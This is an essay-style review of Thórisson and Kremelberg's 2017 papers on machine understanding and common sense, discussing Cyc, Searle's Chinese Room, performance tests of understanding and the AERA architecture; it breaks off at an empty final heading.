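# Thórisson and Kremelberg on machine understanding and common sense

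## The two papers and the view of common sense they dispute

In artificial intelligence (AI), "common sense" usually means the everyday knowledge that nearly everyone has but rarely states, such as that water makes things wet, that people must be awake to eat, and that dead people stay dead. Since the late 1950s, some researchers have held that machines need this knowledge before they can follow a story or cope with a new situation, and some of them have spent decades writing it down. In 2017, Kristinn R. Thórisson and David Kremelberg published two short papers disputing this approach. They argued that AI researchers should have been building machines that can come to understand things, and that a store of facts about human life is a poor substitute.

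Both authors worked at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. Their field is artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can, whereas most AI programs handle one kind of task that their designers chose. *Understanding and Common Sense*, the longer paper, appeared in the proceedings of the field's annual conference, AGI 2017, held in Melbourne that August. In this paper, Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) ask whether common sense can exist without understanding, and how the two are related. *Do Machines Understand?*, a short review, comes from a workshop at the same conference, and the call for papers (AGI-17, 2017) lists both authors among the workshop's four organisers. In the review, Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) ask whether AI has ever studied understanding in its own right,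 and what a machine would need to have it.

Thórisson and Kremelberg argue that common sense and understanding may well rest on one mechanism in people and animals. In their view, AI research on common sense has mostly tried to give machines the facts that people know, and has paid little attention to how anyone comes to know them. They define understanding by how completely and accurately an agent's models capture a thing and its causes, and they say that no school of AI research has formed around it. The word appears in the names of subfields such as "language understanding" and "scene understanding", but they object in the short review that it tends to mean something as narrow as identifying a target or answering questions.

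### Some terms

A symbolic system is a program that reasons by rules over statements in a formal language, usually written by people. An axiom is a statement that the system takes as given. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a program that must work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its axioms are roughly that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is a real accomplishment, that the accomplishments of those you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the axioms two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps. It therefore concludes that the person is smiling, and the steps also serve as the explanation. Because every one of these axioms has exceptions, the result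 is a good argument but not a proof.

A neural network, by contrast, is a large web of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network's outputs fit a great many examples. Nobody writes its knowledge down as statements. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Neither of the 2017 papers discusses language models, which were not yet the centre of the field.

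Two things correlate when they tend to vary together. A falling barometer correlates with a coming storm, which is enough for a forecast. But pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The short review makes the general point that before you can change one thing by acting on another, you have to know which causes which, or whether something else causes both.

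Finally, the conference paper's example of rain, an open window and books on the sill can illustrate the three kinds of inference. If you know that rain coming through an open window soaks whatever is on the sill, and you see rain blowing in, you can conclude by deduction that the books will get wet. If you have never heard the rule but have lost books this way several times, you may arrive at it by induction, generalising from those cases. And if you come home to wet books under an open window and suppose that it rained, you have used abduction, which picks the most likely explanation and can be wrong, since somebody may have watered the plants instead.

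### Common sense as a store of facts

The view that Thórisson and Kremelberg dispute goes back to John McCarthy, whose 1959 paper "Programs with Common Sense" proposed a program that would take in statements in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, Minsky and Papert (1970) discussed the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that the crow drops its meat. A child who has understood the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. A machine can't, they argued, because it doesn't know that people speak for purposes other than telling the truth, when to expect flattery, or what crows sound like. Neither simpler grammar nor stronger logic would help, but with enough knowledge of this kind, even a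 trivial deductive program might be able to answer. They were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with "the equivalent of less than a million statements".

Thórisson and Kremelberg quote that figure and suspect that later projects adopted it without much argument. But they are a little hard on the memo. They say it always puts "understanding" in quotation marks when writing about machines, which they read as a sign of distrust, yet Minsky and Papert ask without quotation marks how to build a system that can understand a child's bargaining. Minsky and Papert also didn't think stored statements would be enough. They expected that past a certain threshold, a system could propose its own models, debug them, and learn by reading, arguing and experimenting. This is close to what the 2017 papers propose, and the disagreement is over whether hand-written statements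 can get a machine to that threshold.

Later projects continued to emphasize the quantity of knowledge. ConceptNet, which Hugo Liu and Push Singh described in 2004, held everyday knowledge about space, physical things, time, social life and psychology in semi-structured English. Liu and Singh thought that keyword and statistical methods gave too shallow an understanding of text, and they called for larger stores of knowledge. Thórisson and Kremelberg see such systems as similar to one another, each a database with hand-written rules that people write much as they write ordinary business software.

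### Cyc and its million axioms

The largest of these projects by far is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in Austin, Texas, in 1984. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains why his team chose to type everything in by hand. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators, and only a reader who knows something about police and demonstrators can tell. A program therefore needs common sense to read, so it cannot start by acquiring common sense from reading. Lenat's solution was to write about a million axioms by hand as a "critical mass". From the mid-1990s, the system would then collect further knowledge by reading and machine learning.

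The procedure was laborious. Cyc's staff searched passages of text for places where the writer relied on something the reader already knew. In Lenat and Marcus's example, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". The reader knows that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would generalise this as far as was safe (animals have heads), add that nothing normally has more than one, and enter the result in CycL, Cyc's logical language. Nearly every entry holds only by default. When entries conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and prefers, for instance, the more specific ones.

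The conference paper questions whether knowing the name of some country's third president counts as common sense, and Cyc's builders would have said it does not. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account by Cyc's own company, Cycorp, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) explain that the first task was to supply what writers leave out. Cyc needed facts like a president having to be alive, rather than encyclopedia facts like Lincoln's assassination.

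According to Thórisson and Kremelberg, Cyc's builders predicted that one million axioms would be enough for the system to start reading and learning mostly by itself. When a million did not produce adequate performance, the builders raised the minimum to two million, but the unexpected failures continued. By April 2017 Cyc held seven million axioms and 630,000 concepts. Thórisson and Kremelberg had seen no evidence that this was enough either, and they suspected that size was not the problem.

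Lenat's 1995 article confirms the million and the date, but the conference paper gives no source for the step to two million. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, because a single axiom saying that occupations are normally separate, plus a thousand or so like "surgeons are doctors", makes another million like "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. A system with fewer axioms can therefore be better. The central charge does not depend on the count, however. Lenat expected Cyc to begin gathering its own knowledge in the mid-1990s, but in 2006 Panton and colleagues still wrote that general knowledge had to be hand-crafted, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus described a process in which software helped but people checked every axiom before it went in.

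### Two tests at second hand

The conference paper relies on two reports for evidence that Cyc performed badly. One is by Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who questioned Cyc in 1994, in what Stanford Magazine calls a short session, and found that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. In a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Finney (2001) summarises what Pratt saw. Cyc had the information that bread is food, but not that bread is not a drink. It had the information that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but no link between hunger and starvation. It had the planets' relative sizes but not their actual sizes, and the information that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. Pratt asked few of the questions he had brought, because they were plainly beyond the system.

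Thórisson and Kremelberg present Pratt's report as an analysis of brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail suddenly and unpredictably outside the cases its builders prepared it for. But most of what Pratt found, by Finney's account, were gaps, and Cyc's builders could reply that each gap could be filled with one more axiom. The more damaging part is Finney's impression that everything depended on whether someone had entered the particular fact. One general axiom separating food from drink would have settled the question about bread, but Cyc still lacked it ten years into the project. Thórisson noticed unexplained inconsistencies in a demonstration he saw in 1998, but the paper does not describe them.

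According to a newspaper article that Finney discusses, in July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult material to encode, then asked them strategic questions. The company said Cyc outscored all the others combined. Finney thought this fitted Pratt's findings, because Cyc was good at combining facts once people had entered them, which is different from having common sense.

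The other report is a 2006 figure, which the conference paper cites as Cycorp conceding that Cyc produced correct facts no more than half the time when it used the web. Panton and colleagues describe a narrower result, from a trial of one way to collect new facts automatically. Given a gap in its knowledge, such as Lenat's occupation, Cyc generated search phrases ("Lenat is a ..."), ran them through Google, translated a match into CycL, discarded anything its existing knowledge ruled out (Lenat cannot be a prime number), and searched again to confirm the rest. In initial trials, human reviewers judged about 50 percent of the resulting sentences correct. Panton and colleagues called this inadequate for a system working alone but potentially very useful for one whose user checks its suggestions.

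So the figure measures an early harvesting tool and is weak evidence of how often Cyc's answers were wrong. In a set of notes titled *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016), a specialist in commonsense reasoning at New York University, presumes that nearly everything in the hand-made knowledge base is true and that the difficulty is measuring how much it leaves out. The 2006 trials do support another of Thórisson and Kremelberg's claims, that no system had yet acquired commonsense knowledge automatically. Cycorp also had programs induce about 150 general rules from facts already in Cyc. Reviewers found 7.5 percent fit to enter unchanged and another 35 percent fit after quick editing. This was about three times faster than writing rules by hand, but a person still had to sort the good rules from the bad.

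### The rusty car and the dragons

The conference paper's examples of brittleness come largely from the folklore of the field, and Cyc's builders tell some of the same stories. In one, someone answers a skin-disease program's questions about a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots all over, and the program diagnoses measles. Thórisson and Kremelberg attribute the error to a lack of contextual knowledge. The program is an expert system, a symbolic program that holds a specialist's rules for one narrow field. Panton and colleagues tell the story to explain why they were building Cyc, since nobody had told the expert system that inanimate objects don't get diseases. The story is therefore evidence against narrow symbolic systems, but it doesn't show whether a broad one would do better.

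In the other well-known example, a child asks whether knights slay fire-breathing dragons, and the father says yes. The child then asks whether such dragons exist, and he says no. People can change their background assumptions like this and still follow the conversation. The conference paper lists this ability among those that are difficult to program into a reasoning engine based on "augmented first-order logic".

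Cyc is an engine of that kind, and its designers had a method for this case. Panton and colleagues use an almost identical exchange, about Dracula and vampires, to introduce microtheories. A microtheory is an explicit context with its own background assumptions, and every assertion in Cyc belongs to at least one. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but can contradict those in another, so vampires can exist in the microtheory of vampire fiction and not in that of the real world. An assertion can also move between contexts if its assumptions are included. For example, the assertion that you can see other people's noses holds in ordinary light but not in total darkness. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and Lenat and Marcus report that it could name several Jedi when asked about Star Wars and deny that there were any in reality.

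Neither of the 2017 papers mentions microtheories, although the conference paper cites both the 1995 and the 2006 articles that describe them. This omission weakens its complaint that Cyc's "choice of a single ontology" may help to explain its brittleness. An ontology is the set of categories and relations in which a system describes the world. Cyc's microtheories do share one vocabulary, so the complaint is literally true, but this did not force Cyc into a single account of what exists. The complaint that such systems cannot choose between reasoning methods is also weak. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoning programs by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023, and for each step of a problem it picks the most efficient one that can make progress. Around 2013 its team switched off the general-purpose theorem prover, the method of last resort, after more than a million queries in a row had run out of time.

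Contexts help less with the remaining examples. A rock can serve as a table, though it has no legs, and the woods can be somebody's "home away from home". No one can prepare a microtheory for every odd use of an object or every figure of speech. Cyc can combine the contexts it has, but people supplied the knowledge in them, and the main objection in the 2017 papers is to this dependence on people.

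### Cyc since then

Cyc outlived most of its rivals as a business. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered its move into commercial use. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertises tens of millions of rules and criticizes machine learning for finding correlation rather than causation, a complaint Thórisson and Kremelberg also make about purely statistical methods. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early-onset osteoporosis. Such chains also yielded further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check against patient records. Lenat and Marcus give no success rate, but the case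 shows that hand-written axioms can support causal explanation and prediction, two things such systems should do badly according to the 2017 papers.

Davis wrote in 2016 that the AI community on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", that very few people outside the company used it, and that astonishingly few examples of what it could do had been published. He added that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for thirty years. Lenat died in August 2023, a month after finishing the paper with Marcus, in which they propose combining Cyc with language models and concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) says that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

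## What the authors mean by understanding, and how to test for it

Thórisson and Kremelberg's case against stored facts depends on understanding being more than a large stock of true statements. They and their colleagues first set out their account of understanding in *About Understanding* (2016). They call it a pragmatic theory, and it concerns the kind of understanding that lets an agent act intelligently towards something in pursuit of its goals.

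The theory starts with a phenomenon, written Φ, which can be any part of the world that someone picks out, such as an object, a process or a state of affairs. Φ has elements (φ₁, φ₂ and so on) and relations, such as one thing causing another or being part of it. Inward relations connect the elements with each other. Outward relations connect them with the rest of the world and make up the context of Φ. In a pocket calculator's adding circuit, for example, inward relations hold between the components, and outward ones run to the keys, the battery and the display. An engineer who knows only the inward relations understands the circuit but not what it is for, while someone who knows only the outward ones can use the calculator without knowing what is inside.

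An agent's knowledge of Φ consists of a set of models, M. How well the agent understands Φ depends on how many of Φ's elements and relations M represents (completeness, U1) and how correctly it represents the relevant ones (accuracy, U2). Understanding is therefore a matter of degree. In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Bieger and Thórisson say it is perfect when the models capture all of Φ's relations completely and accurately, though they don't expect this for the outward relations of anything complex.

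Neither paper explains how to count elements or how to weigh U1 against U2. A physicist would list far more elements in a circuit than an electrician would, so the same models could cover nearly all of the electrician's list but much less of the physicist's. The definition therefore works better for ranking two agents, when one agent's models contain everything in the other's and more, than for scoring either one.

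### One circuit, four tests

Thórisson and colleagues propose testing an agent's understanding of Φ by whether it can predict Φ, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and re-create it. They regard prediction as the weakest evidence and re-creation as probably the strongest. Bieger and Thórisson illustrate the tests with a binary adder, a circuit that adds three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. It outputs the total as two binary digits, X for the ones and Y for the twos.

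The path to X uses two XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate combines A and B and sends its output to point R, while C goes to point S. The second gate combines R and S into U, which goes to X. Bieger and Thórisson add delays so that a system has to reason about time as well as logic, but they don't specify how long the delays are. Suppose A and B take 2 clock ticks to affect R, C takes 4 to reach S, U takes 3 to reach X, and the gates themselves take no time.

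To test prediction, an examiner gives the system the values of some variables at some times and asks about others. If R is 1 and S is 0 at tick 6, the system can deduce that X will be 1 at tick 9. If it is told only that X is 1 at tick 9 and is asked what R was at tick 6, it needs abduction. Even perfect understanding won't settle the answer, because S could have been 1 instead of R.

An examiner can also ask about two variables that don't affect each other, such as X and Y. If we ignore the delays and assume the inputs are random, X is 1 for four of the eight possible inputs, and Y is 0 for three of those four. Someone who has only watched the outputs can therefore guess that Y is 0 when X is 1 and be right three times out of four. But as with the barometer and the storm, the correlation doesn't help them change the outcome. Wiring X permanently to 1 won't switch Y off, because both outputs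 depend on A, B and C.

For goal achievement, Bieger and Thórisson suggest a task in which every variable starts at 0. The system controls A and B, can only observe C, and must get X to 1 before tick 10 while another signal, Q, stays at 0. Suppose that Q turns to 1 whenever A and B are both 1. The system can plan by working backwards from the last tick that counts:

| Tick | What has to happen | Reason |
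|---|---|---|
| 9 | X is 1 | This is the last tick before the deadline |
| 6 | U is 1, so R and S differ | U takes 3 ticks to reach X |
| 4 | The system sets A and B | They take 2 ticks to affect R |
| 2 | The system reads C | C takes 4 ticks to reach S |

If C is 0 at tick 2, S will be 0 at tick 6, so R must be 1. The system therefore sets A to 1 at tick 4 and leaves B at 0. If C is 1, R must be 0, so the system keeps A and B at 0. Setting both to 1 would also make R 0, but it would switch Q on.

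A system that understood the delays would find an easier plan. No change to C can affect S before tick 4, so S is certain to be 0 at tick 2. If the system sets A to 1 at the start, R becomes 1 at tick 2 and X becomes 1 at tick 5, whatever C does. But if C took only 1 tick to reach S, an opponent in control of C could watch A and B and always make S match R. The task would then be impossible, as Bieger and Thórisson point out for a short enough delay. A system with a model of the circuit could work out why a memorised recipe no longer worked.

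Thórisson and colleagues consider explanation a stronger test than reaching a goal, because an agent can sometimes reach a goal through "hacks" and "back doors" without a correct causal model. To explain something, the system has to pick out the causes that matter. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If one input was already 1 and the gate switched on when the other changed, a good explanation names the input that changed. Printing out everything the system knows doesn't count as an explanation. Bieger and Thórisson also reject the answer that a picture shows a dog because the first pixel is a certain colour. They want an answer like fur, two ears and a leash, and then an answer to "why do you think that's an ear?" Such follow-up questions, and questions about unfamiliar cases such as how to play tennis in microgravity, help to show whether the system has a model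 or a set of memorised replies.

Re-creation means building the phenomenon from other materials, or producing a model that leaves nothing about it unexplained. Models count because people can understand things they can't build, such as the solar system. Bieger and Thórisson's example is to build an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, from one AND gate and three NOT gates. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The solution puts a NOT gate on each input, feeds both results into the AND gate, and puts the third NOT gate on its output. The AND gate outputs 1 only when both original inputs are 0, so the last NOT gate outputs 0 then and 1 otherwise. To find this solution, a system has to know what makes something an OR gate and which details of its usual construction don't matter.

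### Doing a task and understanding it

In the short review, Thórisson and Kremelberg reject two opposite inferences from a machine's ability to do a task. One is that the machine must understand the task, and the other is that the task needs no understanding. Either inference makes understanding seem not worth studying, because it leaves getting the machine to perform as the only goal.

Thórisson and Kremelberg argue against the inference from success to understanding because an agent can complete a task by following instructions it doesn't understand. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. The other inference assumes from the start that machines can't understand, so a machine's success can't be evidence for that assumption.

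They then imagine two systems, A and B, that are identical except that only B can acquire and improve its knowledge and understanding by itself. If acquiring understanding is central to having it in the general sense, they argue, then A does not understand. This standard differs from the one in the 2016 theory. A and B presumably have the same models, so U1 and U2 are the same for both, and they currently understand Φ equally well. B is only better placed to improve its understanding later. Bieger and Thórisson are clearer because they separate how well a system understands something from how well it can come to understand new things. To measure the second, they would test the system, let it learn, and test it again.

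The short review's requirements for a machine are also mostly about acquisition. The machine must use experiment and reasoning to find causal and other relations among the things it observes, tell which factors are relevant to a given goal or situation, and build increasingly general models that it can use for all four tests. Without these mechanisms, Thórisson and Kremelberg write, a system relies on "a bag of tricks" and copes badly with its own mistakes and with changes in its surroundings.

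### The Chinese Room

The Chinese Room is the best-known argument that a program could perform perfectly and understand nothing. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, and he follows English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background knowledge, for example about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

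Thórisson and Kremelberg agree that there is little if any understanding in Searle's Chinese room, but they don't think this shows that machines can't understand. They compare the room to an enormous lookup table that somebody else filled in. The man inside can't check what the rules refer to or whether they are any good, so his knowledge is not grounded, meaning that nobody has verified it against experience the system can draw on. If the system had acquired the table itself, and kept testing and updating it, they would say it had the beginnings of true understanding. They also argue that covering everything people can write about would take more rules than there are atoms in the universe, so a real system would have to generalise, and to generate new rules from observation as the world changed. They conclude that Searle's argument may work against expert systems, but not against AI as a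 whole.

Thórisson and Kremelberg describe Searle's Chinese room as translating English into Chinese, and object that good translation would need knowledge of the world as well as rules. In Searle's version, the man answers questions instead of translating, and the first batch of Chinese writing he receives supplies some of that knowledge. Searle also lets the man run any formal program, including one that generalises, so the number of rules isn't central to his argument.

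The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sorts the replies to Searle by how much they concede. Thórisson and Kremelberg fit best with those who concede that the room doesn't understand but hold that a different system could. The usual example is a robot with cameras and limbs that learns by seeing and doing. Searle had already considered a version in which some of the symbols come from a camera and some of those the man in the room hands back move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know either of these things and is still only matching shapes.

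This is a serious problem for the appeal to grounding. The man could also do the checking by hand. He would compare the symbols his rules predict with the symbols that arrive, cross out rules that fail, and write new ones. The table would then be grounded in Thórisson and Kremelberg's sense, and he would still know no Chinese. To say that there is understanding here, they would have to say that the whole system understands although the man does not. This is the "systems reply", which they reject for the original room, or accept only for some weak form of understanding. They could consistently accept it for a grounded system, but then their answer to Searle would depend in large part on the systems reply.

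Thórisson and Kremelberg also suggest that Searle may agree with them about causes, because he wrote that a machine would need the "causal powers" of the brain, which they read as knowledge of causes. They admit that they may be reading this into him, and they are, because Searle means the brain's power to produce mental states. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he left open whether other materials could also produce mental states. He denied only that running a program could ever be enough to produce them.

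### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and some researchers think consciousness is what machines lack. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* (2022), an article in Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience, lists Thórisson and Kremelberg among those who argue that a machine can understand without it. The article's main example is a cubist still life by Picasso. Most people see only abstract shapes at first, but after someone outlines the lemon and the glasses, they can find these objects in the original, often with a pleasant feeling of sudden insight. The article hypothesises that human understanding is more robust than a machine's, generalises better and grasps meaning authentically, partly because people consciously experience the wish for insight, the joining of very different ideas, and the reward.

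Thórisson and Kremelberg exclude consciousness in two footnotes. They limit themselves to aspects of understanding that information structures could in principle reproduce. Because their definition is purely functional, they give consciousness little or no weight as an argument against machine understanding. They also want "understanding" to refer to something researchers can measure. Their choice of what to study doesn't show that consciousness is unimportant to understanding.

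But the hypothesis does little to weaken their position. The article presents it as needing further analysis and, ideally, experiments, and most of its evidence from brain studies is correlational. The hypothesis tries to explain weaknesses of image classifiers and language programs from 2021 or earlier. AI systems have since become far more capable, though no one has shown that they are conscious. The claim about authentic meaning is harder to test, because a critic could still say that a machine that passed all four of Thórisson's tests only appeared to understand.

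### Can performance tests detect understanding?

Thórisson and colleagues use four kinds of performance as evidence of understanding, not as a definition of it, so their tests are consistent with understanding and performance being different things. They want all four tests, because leaving any out risks finding understanding where there is none or missing it where it exists. Bieger and Thórisson call understanding an "internal property". They allow that a system without it might pass some of the tests, but think it unlikely to pass them all.

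This reply is reasonable but incomplete. If an agent can get through a task by following a list of instructions, a longer list can include explanations and designs too, so using four kinds of test doesn't by itself rule out memorisation. Variety within each kind makes cheating difficult, such as changed delays, missing parts and follow-up questions that nobody prepared for. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Understanding Is a Process*, citing image classifiers that seem to recognise objects but change their answer when someone adds a tiny amount of noise. They conclude that no single test is enough, and that examiners should probe failures to find the limits of understanding. They also hold that only natural language can reveal understanding, whereas Bieger and Thórisson would accept a technical language or a demonstration.

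Failure can also mislead. Bieger and Thórisson note that a system with accurate models may still get a prediction wrong because it is bad at abduction. Ideally, they would examine the system's models in the re-creation test, but it would then no longer be a test of performance. In 2017, few if any AI systems could present their models in a form that anyone could evaluate.

In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish model-based accounts, in which understanding consists in what a system has inside it, from ability-based accounts, in which it consists in what the system can do. Either kind can also include requirements about the system's history or its conscious experience. They don't cite Thórisson's work, but his theory is clearly model-based. Grounding adds something like a requirement about history, and the theory has no requirement about experience.

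Their main example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as half of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity) times the time squared, and gets 76 percent because it leaves out air resistance. On Thórisson's theory, EQUATION should count as understanding more, because its model, though incomplete, represents how the distance depends on gravity and time. LOOK-UP would count as understanding more only if understanding consisted in test results. Thórisson's other tests would show EQUATION's advantage. For a two-second fall on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, EQUATION needs only a new value for *g* to give about 3 metres instead of about 20, while LOOK-UP needs a new table.

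Chen and colleagues also report a real case of good performance with a bad model. A system trained on taxi routes became good at predicting them, but when researchers reconstructed the street map that its predictions implied, the map contained streets that could not exist. Chen and colleagues add that it is difficult for any model-based account to say which internal properties count as understanding and to find reliable ways of detecting them. Evidence about a system's internal workings is often indirect, and some methods for getting it are unreliable.

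People who agree that understanding depends on internal models can still disagree about which machines have it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands a property of something when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that today's large neural networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Thórisson and colleagues consider reliable prediction the crudest of the four kinds of evidence, so a network could meet Freeborn's standard and still fail theirs if its model had the causes wrong.

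## Why they say common sense needs understanding

Near the end of the conference paper, Thórisson and Kremelberg put forward five hypotheses, which connect their theory of understanding to the failures of systems like Cyc. Arranged as an argument, they are:

1. Common sense requires understanding.
2. To acquire understanding, a system needs fine-grained models, each a very small model of one relation. It also needs ampliative reasoning, which combines deduction, induction and abduction and so can reach conclusions that go beyond its premises.
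3. To ground what it learns, the system must be able to run experiments in the part of the world it is learning about.
4. Symbolic systems are brittle because they lack proper mechanisms for acquiring understanding.
5. Symbolic systems are also brittle because they cannot resolve the contradictions that their programmers wrote into them.

If this is right, a system without small models or experiments can't have common sense, however many facts people type into it. Thórisson and Kremelberg hope they have found something worthwhile in the list as a whole, but allow that it may be only "one junction out of a thousand or a million".

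### What a string can do

Their main example comes from Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that you can pull something with a string but not push it. A symbolic system might represent "string" as one node in a network of concepts that are all about equally general. Thórisson and Kremelberg doubt that such a network could handle variations among strings. Strings woven in different ways behave differently, and a short piece of stiff plastic string can push something. A string dipped in superglue can too, if it hardens enough, though it is then unclear whether to call it a string.

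Suppose instead that a system has four small models. Pulling on something flexible straightens it, so the pull reaches the other end. Pushing on the end of something thin bends it sideways once the push passes a limit. That limit rises with stiffness and falls with length (halving the length of an ideal thin rod quadruples the limit). Drying glue makes a string stiffer. The system can now deduce that a glued string may be able to push a button, although nobody told it so. It can use the same models for hair, fishing rods and uncooked spaghetti.

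In Thórisson and Kremelberg's scheme, a system assembles each concept from whichever small models the current task needs, so concepts have no fixed definitions. One model can be part of many concepts. Assemblies that keep proving useful become the system's general or "common sense" concepts. Because the models are small, the system can take in a new fact by changing only a few of them.

The string example also helps explain the hypothesis about contradictions. If one programmer entered that strings can't push, and another entered that a particular string pushed a button, Cyc could weigh the two entries and treat the more specific one as an exception. But if it has no knowledge below the level of "string" and "push", it can't work out why this string is an exception or which others will be, while a system with knowledge of stiffness could.

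Still, a person could write the four models by hand in Cyc's own language. Thórisson and Kremelberg would reply that lower-level knowledge like this lies behind virtually everything people know, so nobody could write it all down. The amount of work is a good reason to want a machine that learns, but it doesn't show that symbols are the wrong material.

### Common sense without people

Thórisson and Kremelberg also object to defining common sense as what most people know. They think a machine raised in an environment very different from ours should still have common sense, because it would have generalised from its own experience. For example, a robot that has always worked in an orbiting space station would expect a cup to float when released, and would move about by pushing off the walls. It would do badly in a quiz about kitchens, but it could still have common sense as Thórisson and Kremelberg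 understand it. Cyc might do better in the quiz without having common sense in that sense.

This makes the idea more general, but it also changes the subject. A machine has to know about flattery to follow the fable of the fox and the crow, and a household robot has to know that people don't want soup on the carpet. The robot from the space station would have to learn such things by spending time with people. So Thórisson and Kremelberg could be right that their kind of common sense needs understanding without having shown that the kind Cyc's builders wanted needs it too.

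### Necessary, but in what sense?

The conference paper's title suggests, as a question, that understanding and common sense are two sides of the same coin, which would mean that you can't have either without the other. The hypothesis is weaker, because it makes understanding necessary for common sense but leaves open whether it is enough. A program could understand an adding circuit perfectly and know nothing about bread or rain. Thórisson and Henry Minsky later made the same reservation about general intelligence in the abstract of a 2022 paper, listed in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*, where they call causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for it.

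If common sense requires understanding and Cyc has no understanding, then Cyc has no common sense. That still wouldn't show that Cyc fails unexpectedly because it lacks common sense. Neural networks that classify images can be brittle too, even though nobody wrote their knowledge as symbols. Perhaps they also lack understanding, as Thórisson and Kremelberg would expect, or perhaps any system tends to fail on cases that its preparation didn't cover.

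A larger difficulty is that Thórisson and Kremelberg use "understanding" in more than one sense. They repeat the 2016 definition, which describes the state of an agent's models. Elsewhere, they treat understanding as the use of models to interpret what the agent senses and to plan. When they defend the claim that common sense requires understanding, they call understanding "the process by which one can acquire reliable, useful knowledge". That last sense makes the claim nearly true by definition, because they take common sense to be general knowledge that a system has built from its own experience, and a system can't build knowledge without some process for building it.

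The claim that common sense needs understanding is more informative if understanding is a state of an agent's models. The paper opens by asking about such a state, namely whether someone could have common sense about a subject without any understanding of it. Everyday life seems to offer examples, such as the many people who know not to put a fork in a microwave oven but couldn't say why. Thórisson and Kremelberg can answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that someone who knows the fork may cause sparks has at least one causal relation right.

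However, this answer reduces the claim to a much weaker one, that people with common sense have some correct models, however few. Under the 2016 theory, part-whole relations count as well as causal ones, so even knowing that horses have heads would be some understanding. Almost any knowledge would then qualify, including much of what Cyc's staff typed in. Thórisson and Kremelberg don't say how much understanding common sense requires, which they would need to do to keep the claim interesting.

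### How AERA learns

They offer as evidence an agent called S1. It runs on AERA (the Auto-Catalytic, Endogenous, Reflective Architecture), which Thórisson's group built with European partners to put their ideas into practice. An AERA agent starts with a "seed", a small amount of code and knowledge that its designers write, and is meant to acquire the rest itself.

*Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, describes how AERA learns. AERA stores each observation as a fact with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a period during which it holds. It starts learning when a prediction turns out wrong or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It then generates small candidate models, each treating one observed thing as the cause of another. It gains confidence in the models that predict well and discards or replaces those that don't.

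Suppose S1 has a model in which answering a question leads the interviewer to say "thank you". After answering, S1 runs the model forwards to predict thanks. If its goal is to be thanked, it runs the model backwards from that goal and plans to answer. AERA's learning, planning and attention all result from running many such models at once, with most computing time going to the goals and predictions that seem most valuable. AERA has no separate components for these functions.

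These models are closer to symbolic AI than the 2017 argument might suggest. Nivel and colleagues compare the models' size to that of the if-then rules in Soar, a long-established symbolic architecture. Unlike those rules, AERA's models run both forwards and backwards and represent time in detail. The most important difference for this argument is that AERA writes most of its rules itself.

### What S1 learned

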